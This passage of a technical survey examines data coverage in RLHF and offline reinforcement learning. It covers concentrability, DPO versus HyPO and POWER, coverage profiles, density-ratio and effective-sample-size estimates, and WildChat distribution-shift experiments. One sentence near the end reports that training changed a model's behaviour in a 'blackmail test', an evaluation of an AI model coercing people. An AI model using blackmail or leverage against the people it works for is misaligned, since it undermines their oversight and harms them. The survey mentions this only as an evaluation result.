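A firmer limit holds for the exact solution of the training problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's ratio π/π₀ is between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) for every response. The ratio is at most 2.7 with β = 1 and at most about 22,000 with β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 the limit is e²⁰ again, so a weak penalty (small β) gives little protection. A real training run also only approximates the exact solution.

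### Hybrid preference optimisation

Song and colleagues tested a remedy for DPO called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs. At each update, the model also generates new responses to the training prompts, and HyPO uses them to penalise the model's divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with two sizes of the open model Pythia. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs.

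| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO penalises divergence directly, so the lower divergence is unsurprising and the win rates are more informative. They support the idea that DPO suffers from drifting too far, but the experiment did not vary the coverage of the data and so does not test the theorem. HyPO's win rate also remained below that of PPO, a standard online algorithm. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not fully explain why online RLHF works, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

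Density ratios can become extreme in practice. The lowest KL divergence in the table, 27, corresponds to a ratio of about 500 billion, even though the summaries were at most 53 tokens long.

For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

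Training can also make a policy more likely to give good responses that are missing from the data. In a simulation with 100 responses, Song and colleagues described each response by 16 numbers and made its reward a weighted sum of them. The 10,000 preference pairs involved only the first 50 responses, but the features of those 50 varied in every direction of the feature space. Both DPO and an online method made the best response more likely, although it was not in the data, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely. In a second simulation, the 500 responses had no features in common, and the data covered half of them. DPO still moved probability to the unseen half, although the data contained no information about which of those responses were good. As with the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, the effect of missing responses depended on the structure they shared with the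 responses in the data.

### The coverage profile

The results so far concern what a learner can do with a given set of responses. One can also ask whether a model produces good responses often enough for later training to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. Let π be a distribution of good responses and π̂ the model. For each number N, the profile is

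Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y a random response from π. Lower values are better, since the profile gives the share of cases in which the model is at least N times less likely than π to give the response.

In practice, N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives the only correct answer with probability 1/50, it typically takes about 50 attempts to find it. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N works well when the coverage profile is low at N and cannot work well when it is high, up to constant factors in the number of attempts.

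Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises, is a less reliable guide. It equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model plus a constant, so it reflects only the average of log(π/π̂), whereas the profile describes the whole distribution of that logarithm. For example, suppose each prompt has one correct answer. Model A gives it with probability 1/2 on 70% of prompts, 1/50 on 20%, and one in a million on 10%. Model B gives it with probability 1/14 on every prompt.

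| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 30% | 100% |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 10% | 0% |
| Success with 10 attempts | 74% | 52% |
| Success with 100 attempts | 87% | over 99% |

The models have nearly the same KL divergence, but A is better with 10 attempts and B with 100. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained on a graph reasoning task. During training, the KL divergence kept improving while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence did.

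The KL divergence does put an upper bound on the profile, Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1). This suggests that about exp(KL/ε) attempts are enough for a failure rate of ε. For a KL of 2.6 and a failure rate of 10%, that is e²⁶, or about 200 billion attempts, whereas Model B needs only 32. The estimate is also sensitive to length, because the KL divergence of a whole response generally grows with the number of tokens. In the graph task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while the profile at the end of training did not depend on length.

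A model can have an infinite KL divergence and still cover nearly everything. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 throws on average, and the training data consist of 100 throws. There is a 90% chance that all of them are tails, in which case the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.1% for every N above 1.

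Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models that maximise the likelihood of n training examples. With high probability, the profile is at most proportional to

(1/n) · (F/log N + G_N),

plus a small term for the permitted chance of failure. F measures how many models in the class one can tell apart at a fine resolution, and G_N does the same at a resolution that becomes coarser as N grows. The bound has no explicit dependence on response length, whereas bounds on the KL divergence usually do. It assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the usual kind of training algorithm, they show that a dependence on length can return, and that rescaling the size of each update removes it.

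For preference data, the profile indicates whether the reference policy is likely to produce good responses for labellers to judge. If the policy gives a much better answer only once in 10,000 attempts, four responses per prompt will almost never include it. Outside artificial tasks, the distribution π is usually unknown, so one cannot compute the profile directly.

### Average ratios and the cost of pessimism

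Another way to soften the maximum is to take an average. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define the coverage of a policy π by the data source μ as the average of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over responses from π. A ratio of a million that occurs for one response in a million adds only 1 to this average. Extreme ratios still dominate the average if they are more common. In the example above, the average ratio is 14 for model B and about 100,000 for model A.

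Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty links coverage to quality. If π* is the best policy under the penalised goal and π falls short of it by Δ, the average ratio of π* to π is at most

1 + K · Δ/β,

where K is roughly exp(2R/β) and R is the largest possible reward. With no penalty, nothing of the kind holds. If two answers are almost equally good, a policy that always gives one and a policy that always gives the other differ very little in reward, yet neither covers the other at all. The strength of the penalty matters a great deal here too. With R = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 1.9 for β = 1 but nearly 500 million for β = 0.1.

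In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use average ratios to quantify the benefit of pessimism for reward models that learn from numerical scores. Let γ be the typical error in predicting how a response compares with the average response to the same prompt. A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest predicted reward, loses at most 2γ√(C_all − 1), while a pessimistic policy loses at most 2γ√(C* − 1). C* is the average of 1/π₀(y | x) for the best response to each prompt. C_all is the same average for the least likely of the responses that some candidate reward function would rank highest.

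Suppose π₀ gives the best response 20% of the time, but some candidate would choose a response that π₀ gives once in 10,000 attempts. The bound is then 4γ for the pessimistic policy and 200γ for the greedy one. But the pessimistic policy's guarantee requires knowing π₀ and a useful upper limit on γ. That limit can depend on how well the reward functions can represent the truth, which is usually unknown, and Lee and colleagues warn that a worst-case value may be too crude to help.

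Computation is a further obstacle. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that searching for a policy under the least favourable reward function is hard in general, and suggest an approximation that turns the constraint into a penalty. Wu and colleagues avoid pessimism by using a learner that relies on its best estimate of the reward. They can prove a guarantee for this learner because the KL penalty limits the ratio between the optimal policy and π₀. But their bound on the number of comparisons includes a factor of 6 · exp(2/β + 1)/β, which is about 80 billion for β = 0.1. Their experiments were simulations with six possible actions, in which the learner could collect new comparisons, so they do not show how the method performs on a fixed dataset of text.

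POWER, a method by Rashidinejad and Tian, is a version of pessimism that is practical for language models. It resembles DPO but averages log-probabilities over the length of each response and adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. This term helps a response that wins many comparisons more than one that wins once by luck. POWER's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy it is compared against, and the method solves the three-response case in which DPO fails. It does not help when a good response loses its only comparison by chance. To address this, POWER-DL adds "dynamic labels", which reduce the effect of rarely compared pairs so that the model stays close to its original behaviour on those pairs.

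The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models based on Llama-3-8B. Some of the training used responses from an existing dataset, and some used responses that the initial model wrote.

| Prompts and responses | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, model's own responses | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
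| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

If poor response coverage were the main reason for the gains, they should be larger with existing responses, which differ more from what the model would write. For HelpSteer2, the gains are larger with existing responses, at 13.0 points against 6.3. For UltraFeedback, they are about equal, at 4.5 and 4.8 points. The two kinds of training also started from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. The results show that the method works better than DPO on this benchmark, but not how much of the improvement comes from its handling of thin coverage.

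### The same prompts in training and deployment

Most of these analyses share an assumption that limits what they can say about deployment: prompts in training and in evaluation come from the same distribution ρ. The definitions of Zhan and colleagues and of Rashidinejad and Tian are broad enough to allow a difference, but using them that way requires knowledge of the deployment distribution. Without the assumption, the prompt probabilities at the start of this section would not cancel. If prompts in deployment have probabilities ρ′(x), the full ratio is

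[ρ′(x)/ρ(x)] · [π(y | x)/μ(y | x)].

When half of the company's transfer examples show a mistake, the coefficient of 200 calculated earlier is the product of 100 for the prompts and 2 for the responses. An analysis that assumes a single prompt distribution would give a coefficient of only 2. If there were no transfer examples, that analysis would leave transfers out, because Song and colleagues take the maximum only over prompts with ρ(x) > 0.

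Collecting more responses to the same prompts does not solve this problem. Lee and colleagues' error bounds for a finite set of reward functions include a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. They also split 1,000 prompts from seven datasets into 800 for training simple reward models and 200 for testing, and varied the number of scored responses per training prompt from 2 to 512. With 64 or more responses per prompt, learning from differences between responses worked better than learning from the scores themselves. But the test prompts came from the same mixture as the training prompts, so the experiment did not measure performance on new kinds of requests. A company could have half a million scored answers to billing questions and a response coefficient close to 1, and still have no data on how its assistant should handle a money transfer.

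## Whether coverage can be estimated from data

The ratio of 100 for money transfers came from a table that gives the exact shares of training and deployment. A real company has only samples, which are its training data and, after release, a log of users' requests. It cannot turn these directly into a concentrability coefficient, and each measure that researchers use instead leaves something out.

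### Unknown targets, unknown densities and unseen cases

The coefficient C* compares the data with the occupancy of the best policy. Nobody knows the best policy before training, so Steier considers it impossible to compute C* exactly from data. A developer can instead estimate the coefficient C(π) for a candidate policy, such as the model it has just trained. If the company's assistant refuses every transfer and the transfer examples all show refusals, the result can be good because the responses match perfectly, even though the data contain no successful transfer. For prompts, the unknown target is the deployment distribution, which the company cannot sample before release and which may change afterwards.

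Even with a settled target, computing the density ratio requires the probability with which the source of the data produces each response, and a contractor who writes an answer does not attach a probability to it. Chen and colleagues note that, for this reason, the KL divergence and the coverage profile (the share of cases in which the density ratio is at least N) cannot in general be estimated. Developers instead measure cross-entropy, which requires only the model's own probabilities. Cross-entropy exceeds the KL divergence by a constant, the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the responses are and is also unknown. A cross-entropy of 100 could therefore mean a KL divergence of 5 and an entropy of 95, or a KL divergence of 60 and an entropy of 40.

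Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's responses, is an exception because the teacher model provides the log-probability of everything it generates. Chen and colleagues also propose "tournaments", which choose among a few versions of a model by comparing them. In their graph reasoning task, the tournament picked versions that did better in best-of-N sampling than the version with the lowest KL divergence. But a tournament only ranks the candidates and doesn't measure the winner's coverage.

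A maximum is also hard to estimate because a single unseen case can determine it. In the earlier example of an infinite coefficient, one request in 10,000 was of a kind absent from the training data. A log of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, and an estimate from a log without one would be finite. The company would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. A sample of any size could still miss a case with a higher ratio.

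### Response ratios in RLHF

Coverage of responses is easier to estimate in RLHF, because the developer can compute log-probabilities under both the trained model and the reference model. The developer draws a response from the trained model, adds up its token log-probabilities under each model, and subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's to get log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The average of this value over many responses estimates the KL divergence. The share of responses for which π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) is at least N estimates how well the reference model covers the trained one. If 100 of 1,000 responses meet that threshold, the share is 10%, give or take 2 percentage points.

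This calculation describes the preference data only if the reference model wrote the responses with the same sampling settings. When the responses come from people, or from models that do not report probabilities, the denominator is missing. The calculation also applies to the trained model, not to a better one the developer has yet to find.

These ratios become more extreme as responses get longer, as in the earlier example of a 200-token answer. Chen and colleagues prove that even for a model with a single parameter, the KL divergence after training on n examples can be H/(4n) or more, where H is the number of tokens. They also suggest that the number of tokens overstates the effective length, because most tokens are nearly certain given the preceding ones and only a few "pivotal" tokens involve a real choice. Dividing the log ratio by the length makes long and short responses comparable,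 but it can hide a large change at one pivotal token, such as the word "not".

Prompts have no such density. A language model can assign a probability to a prompt, but that probability is the model's prediction, not a measure of how often users send the prompt. Counting copies doesn't help because almost every long prompt occurs only once. Text-distance measures such as MAUVE compare two whole collections and produce a single score, which doesn't show which requests are missing.

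### Density ratios from a classifier

A classifier can estimate density ratios without estimating either density. Steier describes the method for states and actions, and a developer with a log of deployment requests can apply it to prompts:

1. Take equal numbers of training and deployment prompts, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Train a classifier, such as logistic regression, to output c(x), the probability that prompt x came from deployment.
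3. Calculate the ratio w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).
4. Reduce any ratio above a chosen maximum to that maximum.

The third step works because an ideal classifier outputs q(x)/(q(x) + p(x)), where q and p are the deployment and training densities, so its odds are q(x)/p(x). With 10,000 prompts from each source, the company would have 1,000 transfers from deployment and 10 from training. The ideal output for a transfer is 99.0%, which gives the correct ratio of 100. Small classifier errors change the estimated ratio most where coverage is thinnest. Here, an output of 98% would give 49, and 99.5% would give 199.

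A classifier too weak to tell the two sources apart outputs 50% for every prompt, so every ratio is 1 and coverage looks perfect. One that is too strong can separate them by something irrelevant, such as a date or a formatting habit, and produce huge ratios for requests that the training data cover well. The classifier can also overfit, so Steier recommends cross-fitting, in which one part of the data trains the classifier and another part provides the ratios. The cap in the fourth step makes the results more stable by removing extreme values, but those values indicate a gap.

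Steier's version compares the dataset with simulated runs of a candidate policy, so for an agent, errors in the simulation carry over to the density ratios. Steier also lists reliable confidence intervals for such estimates as an open problem, partly because density ratios are hard to estimate when each case has many features.

### Effective sample size

Effective sample size is the number of examples drawn directly from deployment that a reweighted training set is worth. If each training example i has a weight wᵢ equal to its density ratio, the formula is

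ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

When the data contain every kind of request, this equals the number of examples divided by the average density ratio in deployment. For the company, the average is 11.1:

| Kind of request | Share of deployment | Density ratio | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Writing | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Medical | 15% | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Money transfers | 10% | 100 | 10 |

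The 10,000 examples therefore have an effective sample size of about 904. The figure is low because ten transfer examples have to represent a tenth of all requests. Steier interprets an effective sample size of 500 out of 10,000 as meaning that 95% of the data are irrelevant to the target policy, but that interpretation does not fit this case because billing examples represent half of deployment.

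Effective sample size also doesn't show when a kind of request is missing entirely from the training data. If the company deleted its ten transfer examples, the effective sample size would rise from 904 to about 7,600 and the largest weight would fall from 100 to 3.1, although the data would be strictly worse. This is because the weights belong to training examples, so a kind of request with no examples has no weight. A developer therefore has to check separately what share of deployment requests have no counterpart in the training data.

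The same calculation shows that reweighting can do little for whole responses. If the log ratio follows a bell curve with an average of K, the KL divergence, then the average ratio is e²ᴷ. With K = 2, reweighting 10,000 responses from the reference model gives an estimate about as precise as 183 responses from the trained one would. With K = 5, the equivalent is less than half a response. In the experiment with Reddit summaries described earlier, the lowest KL divergence was 27.

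### Ridge leverage scores

A leverage score measures coverage through features and does not need a density. Let x be the list of features of an example, X the table of these lists for all training examples, and λ a small positive constant. The score is

τ(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x,

where I is the identity matrix. It is low if many training examples vary in the direction of x, and high if few do. In the simplest case, each feature marks one kind of request, and the score is 1/(number of examples + λ). With λ = 1, a billing question scores 1/7,001, a transfer 1/11, and a kind with no examples 1.

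Steier computes the scores only for examples in the dataset, so the last of these values would never appear. Applying the formula to logged deployment requests solves this problem. For very flexible features, exact calculation takes time proportional to n³ for n examples, but Steier mentions an approximation with k representative points that takes time proportional to nk².

The scores depend on the choice of features. With the two features used earlier, money and tool use, transfers get a low score if the data contain both billing questions and file searches, even if they contain no transfers. The scores also don't depend on the responses, so ten examples with the same mistake count as much as ten good ones.

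### Counting situations

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures state-action coverage (SACo) as the number of unique state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. The reference dataset records everything an agent did while learning the task online. For large datasets, the paper uses HyperLogLog, an algorithm that typically estimates the number of unique items to within 2% without storing a list of them.

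SACo is easy to compute because it doesn't involve a target policy, but for the same reason it doesn't measure whether the pairs matter. In MountainCar, one of the test environments, the agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill within 200 steps and loses one point per step. In one run, 100,000 steps by a random policy contained 3,315 unique pairs, and 100,000 steps by a trained policy contained 2,947. Yet the random policy's average score was −200, so it practically never reached the top, while the trained policy averaged −119. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that a random policy tries every action, but only in the states it can reach. SACo also counts a pair once however often it occurs. For text, where nearly every prompt is unique, it would measure little more than the absence of duplicates.

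The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses counts to estimate what a sample has missed. If n examples are sorted into categories and n₁ of those categories contain exactly one example, the probability that the next example belongs to an unseen category is about n₁/n. This is because an example removed at random has an n₁/n chance of being the only one in its category, and the next example is in nearly the same position as the removed one.

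If the company sorted its 10,000 training prompts into narrow topics and 300 topics occurred exactly once, the estimate would be 3%. But this estimate is for the next prompt from the same source as the training data, and users may ask for quite different things. None of the four broad kinds in the table occurs exactly once, so the estimate for them is zero, and it would still be zero without the ten transfers.

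The share of requests in a deployment log whose topic is absent from the training data gives a more direct estimate of the uncovered share of deployment. The Good–Turing method, applied to the log, also estimates how many future requests will concern topics the company has never seen and so cannot write examples for. Neither estimate measures how harmful a mistake on those requests would be.

### How well counts predicted performance

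The Linz researchers tested SACo on 150 datasets from six simple control tasks and games. They trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, which gave 6,750 policies. They also measured trajectory quality, the average reward in the dataset relative to random and expert play. Algorithms that pick the action with the highest estimated value, without pessimism, needed high SACo to do well. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, depended on trajectory quality. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the data did well when either measure was high. The results are for the best policy found at any point in training. The researchers identified it by testing policies in the environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

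The closest match between counts and performance comes from factory scheduling. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained policies to assign operations to machines so that all jobs finish as early as possible. Policies trained on random schedules took 10.7% longer than the best known solutions on average, compared with 13.1% for policies trained on schedules from a genetic algorithm, even though the genetic algorithm's own schedules were far better than the random ones. The rank correlation between state-action coverage (SACo) and the excess time was −0.946, so broader coverage went with better schedules. Trajectory quality had no significant correlation with the excess time.

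This correlation calls for caution because it rests on four main datasets and some variants. The datasets also differed in size, although the original definition of SACo requires equal sizes. The reference dataset, built with simple dispatching rules, had 16 schedules per problem, while the random dataset had 100 and the genetic algorithm's had 200. Size alone cannot explain the ranking, however, since the genetic algorithm's dataset had more schedules than the random one but fewer unique pairs.

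The advantage of random data also depended on the task. In scheduling, every step has a reward that exactly reflects the final goal, and every run has the same length. When van Remmerden and colleagues gave runs a 10% chance of ending early at each step, random data gave the worst results, with schedules 39% longer than the best known ones, compared with 27% for data from the dispatching rules. Random data was also no longer better when they replaced the rewards with a crude substitute or gave a reward only at the end. Alignment data resembles these altered versions more than the original task, since a preference usually concerns a whole response and agents' runs vary in length.

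*Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2021) found a weaker relationship. It compared 28 datasets by how random the recorded actions were and how far offline algorithms improved on the average recorded reward. The rank correlation was 0.39 for simulated robots and 0.13 for a set of industrial control problems. For the industrial problems, it rose to 0.83 after the researchers left out datasets from a deliberately bad policy. The share of the state space that the data spanned did not correlate with performance. The researchers point out that exploration may take place in the wrong region. Among three robots with purely random data, the improvement ranged from nearly nothing to a factor of almost 16.

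These studies show that coverage counts can provide information about performance, but how much depends on the algorithm, the reward and the task. None of the studies involved language models.

### The cut-offs of 30 and 100

Steier's survey gives rules for acting on estimates of the coverage measure C*. If the estimate is below 30, coverage is reasonable and pessimistic training is appropriate. Between 30 and 100, the developer should proceed with caution and estimate the new policy's value before deploying it. Above 100, the data do not support an attempt to improve the policy.

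Steier gives no experiment, derivation or citation for these numbers, and the theory does not imply a fixed cut-off. In the bounds described earlier, the number of records needed grows in proportion to the coefficient, so a coefficient of 100 with ten million records gives the same guarantee as a coefficient of 10 with one million. Whether 100 is too high depends on how much data the developer has and how large a loss they can accept.

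A separate test in the survey requires an effective sample size of at least 200, a 99th percentile of the weights of at most 30, and a 95th percentile of the leverage scores of at most 0.5. Steier calls these thresholds "practical defaults" and advises stricter ones when the stakes are high. In the survey's example, a small grid world, 5,000 random runs fail all three conditions, and adding 200 runs near the thinly covered regions is enough to pass. The survey provides no code or data for the example and does not compare policies that pass the test with policies that fail it, so the example does not show whether the thresholds are right.

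The company's data pass this test. The effective sample size is 904. Transfers are only 0.1% of the examples, too few to affect the 99th percentile of the weights, which is 3.1, the ratio for medical questions. With features that mark the four kinds of request, no leverage score exceeds 0.1. Yet the ratio for transfers is 100, at the edge of Steier's worst category. The data would pass more easily if the company deleted the transfer examples.

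The leverage condition is especially weak for large datasets. Leverage scores add up to at most the number of features. A dataset of 10,000 examples fails only if at least 500 of them score above 0.5, which requires more than 250 features. With fewer features, every dataset of this size passes, no matter which situations it leaves out. An effective sample size of 200 is also too small for rare but serious errors. If the assistant sent a payment twice in one case in 1,000, a sample of 200 would most likely contain no such case.

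### How finely to divide situations

All these calculations assume a division of requests into kinds, or a set of features that plays the same role. The company could reasonably have put medical questions and transfers in one category, "high-stakes requests", which would make up 5% of training and 25% of deployment, so its ratio would be 5. The table shows how the results change with the division for the same data.

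| Division | Largest ratio | Average ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests together | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Medical and transfers merged | 5 | 1.86 | about 5,400 |
| The original four kinds | 100 | 11.1 | about 904 |
| Transfers split into domestic (8% of deployment, ten examples) and foreign (2%, no examples) | infinite | infinite | about 1,290, leaving out foreign transfers |

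Merging two categories moves the company from the edge of Steier's worst band to well inside the best. Merging can never raise the maximum ratio, because the merged category's ratio, (q₁ + q₂)/(p₁ + p₂), always lies between the two original ratios. It can never raise the average either. The Linz researchers prove a similar result for the entropy of a policy's visits, the quantity behind SACo: merging states or actions can lower it but not raise it. Good–Turing estimates range even more widely, from 100% if every prompt is its own category to zero if all prompts are in one.

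Continuous measures still require a choice about which cases count as similar. Van Remmerden and colleagues also measured how close good schedules were to their nearest neighbours in each dataset, using embeddings from a trained network. This requires no categories, but which cases count as close depends on the network. The measure did not correlate significantly with performance.

Dividing situations into categories assumes that examples of one case in a category will teach the model how to handle the others. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a formal condition under which merging states is harmless. Corresponding actions in the merged states must earn the same reward and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Medical questions and transfers clearly do not meet this condition, since a wrong dose and a duplicate payment have different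 consequences and call for different next steps. For most pairs of requests the answer is less obvious, and checking the condition requires knowing the rewards, which the developer is trying to learn from the data.

Different people can justify different parts of a division. The company's payments staff know that a foreign transfer may be impossible to reverse, and clinicians know which medical questions look alike but need different answers. Automatic grouping by embeddings does not use this knowledge because it reflects similarity of wording or topic. But specialists may not know which situations the model treats as similar. In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, training on ordinary conversations about ethical dilemmas improved behaviour in the blackmail test far more than training on transcripts that closely resembled the test, which few people would have predicted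 from the prompts.

The developer can test a proposed category by training on one part of it and measuring performance on the rest. If a model trained only on domestic transfers handles foreign ones equally well, that is some evidence for treating them as one category. The evidence applies to that model and to the errors the test can detect, so a new model needs a new test. Coarser categories always give better coverage figures, so a developer who reports coverage has an incentive to merge categories. Merging would be harder to hide if the developer fixed the categories before calculating anything and also reported results for finer ones.

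## Gaps between training prompts and real user traffic

Measuring the gap between training prompts and real user traffic requires a sample of that traffic. Much of the research relies on two public collections of real conversations.

WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to use the logs, which include the time of each message and a location estimated from the user's IP address. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that visitors to the Arena came to test models, so their conversations are shorter and include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. WildChat is closer to everyday use, but it represents people who found a free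 research service, not the customers of any particular company. Neither collection records agents working with tools.

### Measures of distance between collections

The simplest comparison sorts both collections into topics and compares the shares, as the table for the company does. MAUVE automates this and reduces the result to one number:

1. Convert every prompt in both collections into an embedding.
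2. Pool the embeddings and group them into clusters of similar prompts.
3. Calculate the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. This gives two distributions, P for training and Q for deployment.
4. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculate the KL divergence of P from R and of Q from R.
5. Draw the results as a curve and measure the area under it.

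The score is 1 if the two collections have the same share in every cluster and close to 0 if they have almost no clusters in common.

The mixture keeps the divergences finite, because R gives some probability to everything that occurs in either collection. This makes the score stable but poor at detecting missing data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of MAUVE that uses only the half-and-half mixture, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. For the company's four kinds of request, it is 0.054. If the company deletes its ten transfer examples, the concentrability coefficient rises from 100 to infinity, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.056. A distance of this kind measures how much two collections overlap overall, so it can be small even when the training data has no examples of a rare or dangerous kind of request.

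Three other measures compare training prompts with deployment prompts. The Δ-score is the probability that a random deployment prompt is at least as typical of the training collection as a random training prompt, with typicality rated using embeddings. It is 0.5 when the collections match and lower when deployment prompts are less typical. BLEU, developed to score machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words the collections have in common, so two requests for the same thing in different words score badly. Perplexity measures how well a language model trained on one collection predicts the text of the other. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

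### The LENS experiments

Seegmiller and Preum applied all four measures to WildChat in a framework called LENS, and also tested how much the shifts affect a model's answers. They took the first prompt and first answer from 479,000 English conversations and split them in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the conversations by date into 12 equal groups, which they call "months", and tested models trained on earlier months with prompts from later ones.
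- **User group.** They treated each internet address as one user, and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight of the nine combinations had enough data.
- **Place.** They compared California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and Tokyo.

These splits gave 192 settings, each pairing a source of training data with a different source of test prompts. Each setting compared two copies of the same base model. The mismatched copy was trained on data from the training source, and the matched copy, which Seegmiller and Preum call the oracle, was trained on data from the test source, excluding the test prompts. Both learned to imitate answers from OpenAI's models, using 10,000 examples each, or 5,000 for places. GPT-4o then judged their answers to 100 test prompts. With 27 mismatched training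 sets and three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the experiment covered 81 mismatched models and 57,600 comparisons.

The table gives the averages. Wins and losses are those of the mismatched model.

| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
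| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Real prompts clearly differ by date, user and place, since WildChat subsets split along these lines are much farther apart than random halves are. Perplexity hardly changed with these shifts. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard for them to predict.

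The paper's abstract reports a "73% average loss", which means that the mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average, not that the quality of its answers fell by 73%. A model can lose a comparison with an answer that is usable but slightly worse than the other. The loss rate also needs a baseline. In the time splits, 16% of comparisons were ties, so two equally good models would each have lost about 41%. The mismatched model lost only slightly more, 44%, but its disadvantage grew with the age of the data. For example, one model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

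### Why a smaller shift went with larger losses

User groups differ less from each other than months do on all four measures, yet their loss rate is about twice as high. Places differ much more than user groups, with a MAUVE of 0.05 against 0.61, but the loss rates are almost the same. Distance is more informative within a single kind of split. For example, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on California had an unusually high MAUVE for places, 0.54, and lost 77% of comparisons, less than the average for places. But the time splits also had an average MAUVE of 0.54, and their loss rate was 44%, so a developer could not use MAUVE alone to predict the harm from a shift.

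Part of the explanation is how Seegmiller and Preum built the splits. For user groups and places, all of the matched model's training data came from the test source, and none of the mismatched model's did. For time, the matched model trained on a sample from all months through the test month. When the test month was 7, only about an eighth of that sample came from month 7, and about half came from months 0 to 3, the months the mismatched model in the example had trained on. The two models in a time split therefore had similar training data, which would keep the loss rate down however much the test prompts had changed. A matched model trained only on recent prompts might have won more often, so the experiment may understate the harm of training on old data.

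This does not explain the size of the other losses. Excluding ties, the matched model won about 98% of comparisons between user groups, a surprisingly high rate for two copies of the same model, each trained on 10,000 examples from similar teachers. Differences in the quality of the groups' training data do not explain this rate. Every group supplied both training data and test prompts, so a group with better answers would have won on other groups' prompts too, but mismatched models won only 2% of the time.

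Near-duplicate prompts could explain part of the loss. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but not prompts that fill in the same template. In a sample they read, prompts from high-volume users repeatedly followed one template, which asked for a very short reply to a given message and nothing else. A matched model trained on hundreds of these learns the expected format. However, near-duplicates cannot explain all of the loss. A quarter of the user-group settings tested models on low-volume users, whose prompts were more varied. Because the standard deviation of losses between settings was only about 4 percentage points, the average loss in those settings must still have been about 80% or more.

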